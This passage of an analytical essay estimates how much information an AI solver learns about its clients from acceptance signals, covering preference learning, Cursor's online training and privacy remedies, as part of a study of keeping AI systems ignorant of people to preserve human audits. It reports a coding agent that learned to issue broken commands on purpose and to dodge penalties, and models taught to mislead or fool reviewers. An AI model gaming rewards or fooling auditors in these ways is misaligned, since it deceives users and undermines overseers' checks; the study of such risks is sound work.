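A solver can easily reach the limit of n bits, at least for some preferences, if it chooses each proposal based on earlier responses. The limit is hard to reach otherwise. Suppose the engineer has a hidden cost limit at one of 1,024 positions. A solver that halves the remaining range with each proposal learns all 10 bits from ten proposals. If it instead receives ten responses to randomly chosen designs, it learns 2.9 bits on average, and a hundred such responses yield about 6.

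A response to a random design is informative only if the design costs more than the most expensive one the engineer has accepted and less than the cheapest one they have discarded. As that gap shrinks, fewer random designs fall within it. Each doubling of the number of responses, n, adds about 1 bit until the solver has nearly found the engineer's limit, so the total information grows with the logarithm of n rather than with n.

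A record from ordinary work may contain even less information if most of the designs were well within the engineer's limit. But adaptive questioning reveals little about an engineer who accepts only designs within one step of an ideal position out of 1,024, because the first response provides at most 0.03 bits, whichever design the solver picks.

### Singling out one person

Distinguishing one person from the other eight billion or so takes about 32.9 bits (log₂ of eight billion), so 33 yes-or-no answers have enough possible patterns to give everyone alive a different one. If a client accepts 90 percent of proposals and the solver cannot predict which ones, each response carries at most 0.47 bits, and 32.9 bits take about 70 responses. At 99 percent acceptance they take about 400, or a month of work for an engineer who reviews twenty proposals a day.

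These counts are upper limits, because they assume that every response tells people apart as well as possible, and preferences about brackets may not vary that much. The 4 bits in the line of sixteen designs would narrow eight billion people to 500 million. Somebody who wanted to identify the client would also need another record of the same person's preferences to match against. But the solver may start with a much shorter list of people. If it works for a firm with 1,000 engineers, 10 bits are enough to tell them apart.

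### A lower bound for unreliable answers

Fano's inequality turns a count of bits into a minimum number of signals. Suppose there are M equally likely preference profiles, and the learner names one after seeing all the feedback Y. Measured in bits, the inequality that Scarlett and Cevher present is

P(wrong profile) ≥ 1 − (I(θ; Y) + 1) / log₂ M

The learner starts with log₂ M bits of uncertainty. To be right nearly every time, it has to receive nearly that much information.

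Let M be 2²⁰, or about a million profiles, as there would be if people differed in twenty independent yes-or-no traits. For the learner to be right 90 percent of the time, the feedback must carry at least 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 bits. If 10 percent of responses flip, each signal carries at most 0.53 bits, so the learner needs at least

17 / 0.531 ≈ 32 signals

No method of choosing proposals can lower this minimum, because the chain rule limits adaptive questions in the same way. The minimum rises when acceptances and discards are less evenly split. If the solver expects an acceptance 80 percent of the time, flips included, each response carries at most 0.72 − 0.47 = 0.25 bits, and the minimum is 68 responses.

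A lower bound alone doesn't show that 32 signals are close to enough. To estimate how many are enough, we can treat the profile as a message the person sends over a noisy line, one yes or no at a time. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) draws this parallel for finding a position in an ordered list. For a list of M positions, about log₂ M / (1 − H(α)) questions are necessary and sufficient to make errors rare as M grows, where α is the share of answers that flip and H is the binary entropy function. With a million positions and 10 percent of answers flipped, that is about 38 questions.

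A common method for such searches is to ask the question that splits the remaining probability as evenly as possible, update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and repeat until one profile is likely enough.

Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, prove an upper bound for a version in which the learner names a candidate and the person either confirms it or points in the direction of the right one. The expected number of questions is at most

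(H(θ) + log₂(1/δ) + 1) / (1 − H(α))

where δ is the allowed chance of error. With 20 bits of entropy, δ = 0.1 and 10 percent errors, that is about 46. For answers that say only "higher" or "lower", they prove a similar bound with some smaller extra terms. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a lower bound for large searches of this kind which comes to about 37 here, more than Fano's 32. A well-designed search therefore needs not much more than the minimum.

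The upper bound depends on the entropy of θ, so prior knowledge about people lowers the bound. If the solver assigns some profiles much higher probability than others and starts with 10 bits of entropy instead of 20, it needs at most 27 questions.

All of this requires questions that divide the remaining profiles fairly evenly, and there may be no bracket that half of them would accept.

### Searching with posted prices

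A seller who posts a price learns only whether the buyer accepts it. *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu, 2016) studies how quickly such answers reveal what a buyer values when products have many features.

A list u of d numbers describes each product. The buyer values the product at θ·u, the sum of those numbers weighted by hidden weights θ. In each round a product arrives, the seller posts a price x, and the buyer accepts if x is no higher than θ·u. A price more than ε away from θ·u counts as a mistake, though the seller never learns whether it made one. The same model covers a doctor who learns only whether a dose was above or below the patient's ideal dose.

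With a single feature, this is binary search, and every answer can halve the range of possible values. With d features, each answer cuts the set of possible weights along a flat surface and removes everything on one side. The product determines the direction of the cut, and the price determines its position. If the price puts the cut through the set's centre of mass, each answer removes at least 37 percent of the set's volume, however many features there are.

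A smaller volume doesn't guarantee better predictions. Suppose the seller knows almost exactly how much the buyer values low weight but has little idea how much they value a smooth finish. The set of possible weights is then long and thin. A cut along its length removes half of the volume but leaves the seller as uncertain about the finish as before. Lobel and colleagues show that always cutting through the centre of mass can lead to a number of mistakes that grows with d². Their own algorithm keeps a list of the directions in which the set is already narrow. It widens the set in those directions into a simple box shape before it finds the centre, so the cuts make progress where uncertainty remains. The number of mistakes is then at most of order

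d · log(d/ε)

and they prove that no algorithm can do much better. With ten features and an ε of 0.01 this is about 100, ignoring the constant. Making ε half as large adds only about ten mistakes, so the achievable error shrinks exponentially as mistakes accumulate. Even with unreliable answers, the error can shrink exponentially with the number of questions. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes such a result for a learner that searches for a single number and always asks about the middle of its current beliefs.

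In Lobel and colleagues' model, the seller doesn't control which products arrive, and the guarantee holds even if an opponent picks them to make learning as hard as possible. But the seller must be free to choose the price. If a price is certain to lead to a sale, or certain to prevent one, the cut falls outside the set and the seller learns nothing.

A solver usually doesn't set prices, but it can choose how expensive a bracket to propose, which has the same effect on a client with a cost limit. Control over one number in the answer can be enough for a fast search, even if the client chooses each task. The result assumes that clients respond without errors and that their preferences are weighted sums of the features the solver uses.

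### Training with a few hundred comparisons

Researchers have substantially changed the behaviour of AI systems with very little feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 human answers, collected in less than an hour. For each answer, a person watched two clips of one or two seconds and chose the better one. If every answer had been a choice between the two clips, the 900 answers would have carried at most 900 bits, or about 113 bytes. People could also call a tie or decline to compare, which raises the maximum somewhat. The learning method assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Under that assumption, 5 percent of answers would be wrong, which would reduce the 900 bits to about 640. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reported double backflips from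 300 answers.

The robot learned to move its joints by practising in a simulator. The bits from people's answers were used only to teach it which movements people wanted. People judged less than 1 percent of its experience.

Christiano and colleagues also found that when people answered questions only at the beginning of training, the learned reward captured just part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the two sides hit the ball back and forth indefinitely. Asking new questions about the system's current behaviour during training prevented this. However, choosing the questions for which predictions varied most across several copies of the reward model did not always help, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

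### Fifteen answers about personal taste

Personalisation can take even fewer answers if a system has already learned how people differ. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few base functions, which everyone shares:

r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_J φ_J(x, y)

Each base function φ scores a response y to a request x on one quality, such as formality or brevity, and the λ's are the weights this person gives to those qualities. The system learns the φ's beforehand from many users' comparisons, so it only has to estimate the λ's from a new user's answers. In one data set, using more than about six base functions brought little further improvement.

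Shenfeld and colleagues tried this with 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. The system learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 answers, which gave it at most 15 bits. In the other 15 pairs, one response came from the language model GPT-4o and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 57 to 77 percent).

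The system had received many more bits about other users, who were simulated. A language model played 84 users, each with two of fourteen traits, such as a taste for long answers, and provided 100 comparisons for each. Identifying which of 84 equally likely types a user belongs to takes only 6.4 bits. Real people don't fall neatly into such types, but the calculation shows why a system that starts with a good description of how people differ can learn a lot about a new user from a few answers.

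In a simulated test, 15 questions chosen to reduce uncertainty about the weights worked as well as more than 40 random questions. In another test, judged by a language model, responses guided by people's own written instructions beat generic responses 62 percent of the time, while responses based on five comparisons beat generic ones 77 percent of the time. The five bits from the comparisons were apparently more useful than the written instructions, though this may depend on how well the model followed those instructions. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes such methods for settling on a single value for each weight without tracking how uncertain it is.

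### Hundreds of thousands of automatic verdicts

Language models that learn to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning also receive little information by the usual standards of machine learning. In one experiment in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a model attempted about 10,000 problems 32 times each, and a program marked every final answer right or wrong. At 1 bit per verdict, that makes 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The paper uses this count in an argument about LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. The smallest version had about 3 million such numbers, more than enough to store 320,000 bits, and it learned as well as full training did.

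The true amount was probably lower, because yes and no were not equally likely for every verdict. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) proves the related result that, under mild assumptions, yes-or-no rewards give the strongest training signal when the model succeeds 50 percent of the time. The bits in the experiment contain no information about a client, because they depend on whether a mathematical answer is correct. The experiment shows how much a model can change in response to yes-or-no signals, and acceptance signals have the same form.

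Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that the resulting change to a model can be tiny. They raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school-level word problems from 76 to 91 percent by adjusting 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Adjusting the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions raised the score to only 83 percent.

Those 26 bytes measure only the size of the change to the model. During training, it received about 90,000 verdicts, from four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes through the set. Part of the gain from 76 to 91 percent may reflect how the test was set up, because Morris and colleagues' table for a second experiment, which takes its baselines from earlier work, gives the same untrained model 88 percent on these problems. But in that second experiment, training just 13 numbers raised the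 model's average over six mathematics tests from 40 to 50 percent, compared with 55 percent for training the whole model. The model may have seen similar problems before, which would make it easier to improve.

### Why few bits can be enough

A likely explanation is that a pretrained model needs few bits if they concern whether it completed the task. Pretraining on text provides far more information than a single verdict at the end of a task, but most of it helps to predict details of wording that don't affect success. Morris and colleagues similarly hypothesize that when a model makes many attempts, the features that lead to reward keep appearing in the successful ones, while irrelevant features average out. A model trained to imitate a written solution has to absorb all of it, because the training doesn't distinguish the parts that matter from the rest.

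Training a model on accept-or-discard verdicts works only if it can already do most of what the task requires. Nobody could teach a model English from verdicts alone, because learning English takes far too many bits. Game-playing systems that started from nothing needed enormous amounts of practice for the same reason. Improvements from such training also tend to be limited to tasks similar to the ones rewarded. The explanation fits these observations, but it is still a hypothesis.

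The effect of a few hundred acceptance signals may depend on what information the solver started with. A model trained on a lot of text about people's tastes could use the signals to identify one client's tastes. A restricted solver without that background would have to infer the client's tastes from the signals alone, and would probably need many more of them.

### Acceptance signals at scale in Cursor Tab

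The code editor Cursor has used acceptance signals for training. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that the model handled over 400 million requests a day. If every request had led to a suggestion and every response had carried a full bit, the feedback would have totaled about 50 megabytes a day. The actual total was lower because the model often shows no suggestion.

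The training method lets the model vary its behaviour and reinforces whatever earns more reward. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model gets the highest average reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25 percent. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to more suggestions.

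The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28 percent higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly learned which suggestions people would reject. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

Jackson and colleagues say the model presumably develops an internal representation of the probability of acceptance, or at least of whether it exceeds 25 percent, but they did not look for one. If they are right, a yes-or-no signal has produced the kind of model of humans that concerns Kumar and Garrabrant, one that predicts what people will approve. Jackson and colleagues also report that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, had earlier used a small separate model to decide which suggestions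 to show. That model used eleven features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Jackson and colleagues wanted the main model to stop producing bad suggestions in the first place, so they trained it directly on programmers' responses.

The training required users' responses to the current model, so Cursor released each new version to users, collected their responses and used them for the next training step. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Each version's suggestions therefore depended on responses to the previous one, as in adaptive questioning, although the goal was to increase the reward rather than to learn about users.

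These results don't show how much the model learned about any individual, because the model was trained on everyone's responses together. Many of those responses presumably revealed more about the code than about the programmer.

### From accepted suggestions to lasting edits

By March 2026, Cursor was training its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a process that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and can produce a new version every five hours. In a test against the earlier version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. The improvement per version was hard to detect because the signal was noisy and needed large batches of responses.

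Cursor used real responses because simulated ones were not good enough. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. The real responses were therefore valuable to Cursor partly because they contained information about people, which a restricted solver should not collect.

Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The developers at first left out examples in which the agent had issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers corrected both problems. They argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when real users are trying to get work done, and that each one shows them what to fix.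 Their argument is convincing for tricks that annoy users, but less so for code that stays in place with a fault nobody has noticed, because the reward would count that code as a success.

User responses can also influence a model without entering its training data. Notes on a 2026 talk about Cursor (AI Engineer, 2026) describe an outer loop in which developers test which version users prefer, then use the results to design evaluations and harder training problems.

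Jackson, Trapani and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. A model trained on one organisation's responses would have fewer signals to learn from, but a larger share of what it learned would be about the people who work there.

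## Whether acceptance signals are tolerable for a restricted solver

The case for letting a restricted solver receive acceptance signals has five steps:

1. An acceptance signal carries at most 1 bit on average.
2. Habit and mistakes reduce that amount, often to a small fraction of a bit.
3. Most of what remains is about the task, such as whether a bracket holds, and not about the client.
4. The solver receives few of these signals, or none.
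5. A useful model of people needs more bits than the solver would collect.

The 1-bit limit is arithmetically sound. The next three steps depend on how people use the solver and what its developers do with the responses, and the last step depends on a number nobody has measured.

### Habitual acceptance

A solver that adapts its proposals can get nearly a full bit from each response, as in the search for a cost limit. People who approve almost everything reveal much less. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, asks users for permission before running many commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 percent of these requests, so a response carries at most 0.19 bits on average if the agent can't predict which requests they will refuse. Anthropic suggests that reviewing can become habitual, although most of the commands are probably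 safe to approve.

How often people approve depends on what they are asked to approve. Hyrax, a software vendor that discussed Anthropic's figures in a blog post, reports that users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. A response to a plan can therefore carry up to 0.96 bits, five times as much as a response to a permission request. An engineer deciding whether to build a bracket probably behaves more like someone reading a plan than someone answering a permission request.

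Habit also makes the responses a poor check on the work. In a test that Hyrax describes, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. One of Kumar and Garrabrant's main reasons for keeping a system ignorant of people was to keep human audits reliable. A client who approves without reading reveals little but doesn't check the work, so a designer shouldn't count habitual acceptance as a safeguard.

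### Response time as an extra signal

The 1-bit limit applies only if the solver receives nothing except the decision. Most software also records when people act, and the time a person takes to decide can show how strongly they feel. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop that offers products one at a time, to buy or skip. Shoppers skip nearly everything, so the skips alone reveal little about which products they dislike most. The time taken to skip can reveal more, because people tend to skip quickly when they are sure and more slowly when they are tempted.

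The paper uses a model from psychology in which a person accumulates evidence until there is enough to decide. Let u be the worth of the output relative to the alternative. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at the rate u, with random noise, until it reaches +a (accept) or −a (discard). The chance of acceptance is then

1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

which is the Boltzmann rule again, and the average decision time is (a/u) · tanh(au). A large u, positive or negative, gives fast and consistent decisions. If acceptances count as +1 and discards as −1, then

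u / a = average response / average decision time

The learner can therefore estimate u even when the responses are nearly all the same.

In this model, response times restore much of the information lost when the acceptance rate is high. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) calculates how much they improve estimates. For many proposals of equal worth, its formulas imply that response times add nothing when the client accepts half of the proposals. At 90 percent acceptance, one response with its time is as informative as about two without. At 97 percent it is as informative as nearly five, and at 99 percent about eleven.

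The 2024 paper focused on learners that choose their own questions, but Sawarni and colleagues' method also works when someone else chooses them. Preventing a solver from adapting its proposals would therefore not stop it from learning from response times. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) also uses how long people look at each option.

Real response times are noisier than those in the model. An engineer may take an hour to respond because of a meeting, and someone who approves by habit responds quickly whatever they prefer. The 2024 paper lists unreliable timings from distracted people as a limitation. *ResponseRank* (2025) also discusses complications in the link between time and preference, but cites evidence that response times often correlate with differences in worth that a model learned from choices alone. A developer can easily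 avoid the problem by removing the timestamps and delivering the responses in a batch at the end of the day.

### How much of the signal concerns the client

Let Q be the quality of an output as the task itself settles it, for instance whether a bracket carries its load. If Y is the client's response and θ the hidden preference, the information about the person, as defined at the start, is

I(Y; θ | Q)

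By the chain rule, the information in the response splits into two parts:

I(Y; Q, θ) = I(Y; Q) + I(Y; θ | Q)

The first part concerns the work and the second concerns the client.

Q should not be defined by what all clients agree on. If every engineer prefers a report with neat diagrams, that preference is still a fact about engineers, and a solver could exploit it to get a weak design past them. The measure also has to assume that the solver knows Q, even if it doesn't yet. A solver that can't tell whether a discarded bracket was faulty learns less about the client at first, but it can work out the rest once somebody tests the bracket.

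A budget for one year shows how the amounts add up. Suppose a client responds to 200 outputs a day. On careful reflection they would accept 90 percent of them, but 10 percent of responses are flipped by mistake. The observed acceptance rate is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and each response carries

H(0.82) − H(0.1) = 0.68 − 0.47 ≈ 0.21 bits

That makes about 42 bits a day. If 5 percent of this concerns the client, the solver learns about 2 bits a day about them, or about 530 bits in 250 working days. The true figure would be lower if the solver could predict some of the responses, or if later responses repeated what earlier ones had shown.

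The 5 percent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. In this example the client has good reason to discard 20 outputs a day. The table shows how the result changes as more of those discards are due to taste, if the solver can identify which outputs work but cannot predict the client's taste.

| Working outputs discarded for taste, per day | Share of the information about the client | Bits about the client per year |
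|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 6% | 630 |
| 5 | 28% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 54% | 5,700 |
| 20 | 100% | 10,600 |

The share is always close to the fraction of justified discards made for taste. If we assume it is 5 percent, we therefore assume the client rejects slightly less than one working output a day because they don't like it. That seems plausible for brackets with strict load requirements but much too low for logos or speeches.

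Personal standards can strongly affect which code gets accepted, even where automatic tests exist. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source software review 296 AI-written code changes without telling them who wrote the code. After adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimates that they would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes had bugs that the tests missed, and others were verbose or broke the project's conventions.

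The adjustment for noise used 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them, although all had passed the tests and an earlier human review. At that rate, a decision has an entropy of 0.90 bits. On average, the maintainers judged the same changes to be 90 percent of the way to acceptable, and METR concludes that subjective judgement plays a part in the last step.

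The 0.90 bits are an upper limit on the information about the maintainers, because they include inconsistency. They also include project conventions, which somebody could write down and add to the facts of the task. The reviews were also hypothetical, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that the personal share is small just because a task is technical.

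### How responses reach the solver

A response that stays on the client's computer gives the solver no information. It can leave that computer in three main ways, which differ in how much information they carry and how easily a developer can undo them.

**Training** on the responses changes the solver itself. All 530 bits could reach the solver this way, and they are hard to remove afterwards. Training also rewards the solver for whatever people accept, as with Cursor Tab, so the solver can learn to predict approval even if no developer wants it to. *Observation Interference* (2024) cites two experiments in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

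Training usually combines responses from many clients. A thousand clients like the one in the budget would supply up to 530,000 bits a year about themselves. Information about their individual tastes would be spread thinly over a thousand people, but where their tastes agree, all the responses help show what engineers in general will approve. Kumar and Garrabrant warn about this kind of human model, and a developer could build it without learning much about any individual.

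**Memory** includes the current conversation and any notes the solver keeps between sessions. It can also hold every response, and it lets the solver adapt its questions within a single afternoon. However, a developer can inspect and delete a written record.

**Selection by developers** occurs when people use acceptance rates to decide which version of the solver to release. Picking the best of eight versions conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so doing this every month conveys at most 36 bits a year. This fits Kumar and Garrabrant's view that such selection is weaker than optimisation inside the system, partly because it happens less often.

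Selection based on those few bits still favours versions whose outputs people accept, including versions that fool them. The limit of 3 bits also assumes that the developers only choose between versions. If they read the discarded outputs and rewrite the solver's instructions to fit, they can pass on far more information.

### The missing threshold

The argument for tolerating acceptance signals requires a threshold of information about people below which a model of them is too poor to do harm. Nobody has measured that threshold, and the available comparisons don't suggest that it is well above 530 bits. At 2 bits a day, a solver could have 10 bits after a five-day working week, enough to tell apart the 1,000 engineers in a firm. After eight days it could have 16 bits, more than the 15 that Shenfeld and colleagues' system received from each volunteer.

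The threshold must also depend on what the solver already knows, because a solver that knows how people differ needs fewer bits about each client. Acceptance signals are therefore safer if the developers have kept knowledge of people out of the training data. Gaps in that filtering make the signals more dangerous, and the developers may not notice.

*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information* considers a related plan to hide facts about people from an AI so that it answers questions honestly instead of predicting what a person would say. The essay concedes that moderate leakage might be fine but calls the situation uncomfortable. It compares the plan to "security through obscurity", in which a system is safe only while nobody works out a fixed set of secrets. As an AI becomes more capable, it becomes more likely to work them out, for example from objects and texts people have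 made.

A comment on the essay explains that the leakage is hard to measure because mutual information is defined for a quantity that could have turned out differently. Measuring how much information a system has about humans would require repeating the whole training process in worlds where humans are different. A substitute is to train a second model, an adversary, to extract facts about people from the first one's internal states. But if the adversary already has those facts, its success doesn't show that the first model has them too. If the adversary has too little time or computing power to learn them, the first model may be able to hide them.

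The problem is easier for one client's preferences, because clients differ. Researchers could give simulated clients random preferences, let a copy of the solver work for each, and test how well an examiner can guess the preferences from the solver's later proposals. This would give a lower limit on how much the solver had learned. Finding the threshold would take a second experiment to test whether human auditors miss more faults as the number of bits increases.

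### Remedies and their costs

**Fixed acceptance rules.** An engineer can write acceptance rules before seeing any design and have a program apply them. The program's verdicts then reveal nothing about the engineer beyond the rules themselves. A cost limit chosen from 1,024 possible values discloses 10 bits in total, no matter how many designs the program checks, and the engineer can see exactly what they have disclosed. But written rules leave things out. METR's maintainers refused many changes that had already passed such a program. An engineer who keeps revising the rules after seeing designs they dislike is also giving feedback, and a revised rule can reveal much more than a discard.

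If no responses reach the solver, it cannot improve through use. With sixteen possible positions for the engineer's ideal, a single proposal has at most a 19 percent chance of being usable. The solver can compensate by proposing several designs at once. Designs 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 and 16 include a usable one for every possible ideal, and the solver never learns which one the engineer built. However, the engineer has to look at six designs, and they have to arrive together, because a second request for the same bracket would reveal that the first design failed.

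A solver whose memory is wiped every evening never holds more than about 42 bits from the client's responses. In the budget above, 2 of those bits are about the client. The solver also loses technical lessons, such as which joints broke, unless someone copies them into a separate record. Wiping its memory doesn't undo any training that developers have already done on the responses.

Developers can pool the signals and give the solver only totals. The number of acceptances among 1,000 responses has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most 10 bits, compared with 211 bits for the separate responses in the budget. Pooling protects individuals well, but it doesn't hide what clients have in common, because a separate total for each type of design shows directly which types people like.

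**Random flipping.** Before a response leaves the client's computer, software can reverse it with a fixed probability. Statisticians call this randomised response. Its strength is usually given by a parameter ε. In the version that *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) uses, the learner receives the true answer with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

A smaller ε means more flipping and more privacy. Flipping 40 percent of responses gives an ε of about 0.41, so no single report can change the odds between "accepted" and "discarded" by more than a factor of 1.5. Each response then carries at most 1 − H(0.4) ≈ 0.03 bits.

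In the budget, which already allows for people's mistakes, randomly flipping 40 percent of responses reduces the information from 0.21 to 0.0067 bits per response. If the personal share stays at about 5 percent, the solver learns 17 bits a year about the client instead of 530. But flipping removes technical information at the same rate, so the solver would need about thirty times as many responses to learn as much about which brackets work. Flipping also protects each response better than it protects the person, because the ε's of a client's responses add up. For 200 responses, the combined ε is 81, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. Across many clients, the random flips average out, and shared tastes become visible again.

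**Private training.** *Differential privacy*, the general form of this guarantee, limits how much changing one record can affect the probability of any result. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that language models trained with this guarantee for people's preferences can perform about as well as models trained without it. The guarantee covers single records. A client with 50,000 responses a year would need protection for everything it contributes, which the paper leaves to future work.

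*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) also points out that protecting only the preference does not prevent leakage from the text that people wrote or judged. A request that mentions a wheelchair ramp for the client's mother reveals more than any response to the design.

The good performance of private training is also a reason for concern with a restricted solver. Differential privacy limits what a model learns about individuals but lets it learn what is true of people in general. If a privately trained model pleases people as well as an ordinary one does, it has presumably learned just as much about what pleases them.

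**Private dueling bandits.** Saha and Asi (2024), in *DP-Dueling*, apply the same guarantee to a learner that sees comparisons. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the options still in contention in turn, and compare each with a randomly chosen one from the same group.
2. Keep a running count of each option's wins, with random noise added. The method of adding noise keeps the error small even over many rounds.
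3. Calculate an optimistic and a pessimistic score for each option, allowing for the noise.
4. Drop any option whose optimistic score is below another's pessimistic score. Repeat until one option is left.

With K options and T rounds, the regret is of order

Σ log(KT) / Δₖ + K/ε

if one ignores further logarithms. The first term is about what an ordinary dueling bandit loses, and K/ε is the price of privacy. Saha and Asi prove a lower bound of the same form. Because the price hardly grows with T, privacy costs little in a long run of comparisons.

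The guarantee protects the client from somebody watching the proposals, but here the client needs protection from the algorithm. Changing one answer has little effect on which pairs the algorithm shows later, so an observer can't work out what the client said in a given round. The algorithm, however, receives every answer unaltered and finishes by identifying the client's favourite option. Saha and Asi mention that people could randomise their own answers before sending them, which would protect them from the algorithm as well, but with larger errors.

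### Whether a solver with less information is still useful

All these remedies assume that a solver can do without most of the information about its clients. A commenter on a forum where Kumar and Garrabrant's essay appeared disputes this. The commenter argues that an AI could behave in an enormous number of ways and that each bit of information about what people want rules out half of those remaining, so the most useful systems will be the ones that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly. A system with fewer bits would be less useful, and its performance in some domains would have a ceiling. The commenter doubts that developers would accept such a ceiling without strong international coordination or one developer with a commanding lead.

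The reply also questions the benefit for audits. An audit checks whether a system's output matches what people want. Any system that passes reliably must have some information about what they want, and so at least part of a human model.

The objection is strongest for work that consists of predicting people, such as marketing. It is weaker for engineering, because many of the bits that make a design useful are about materials and loads. The client can also supply some of the remaining bits without giving them to the solver. For example, an engineer who receives all sixteen bracket designs and picks one contributes 4 bits, and the solver receives none of them.

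Having the client choose from a menu of designs only works for small choices. A preference with 20 bits of entropy would require a menu of about a million designs, so the client has to describe what they want. The description gives the solver information about the client, but the client decides what to include, and the developers can delete the description when the job is done.

Some wants are hard to describe in advance, and people recognise them only when they see an example. The client's responses may then be the only practical source of the missing information, and without those responses the solver would have to guess.
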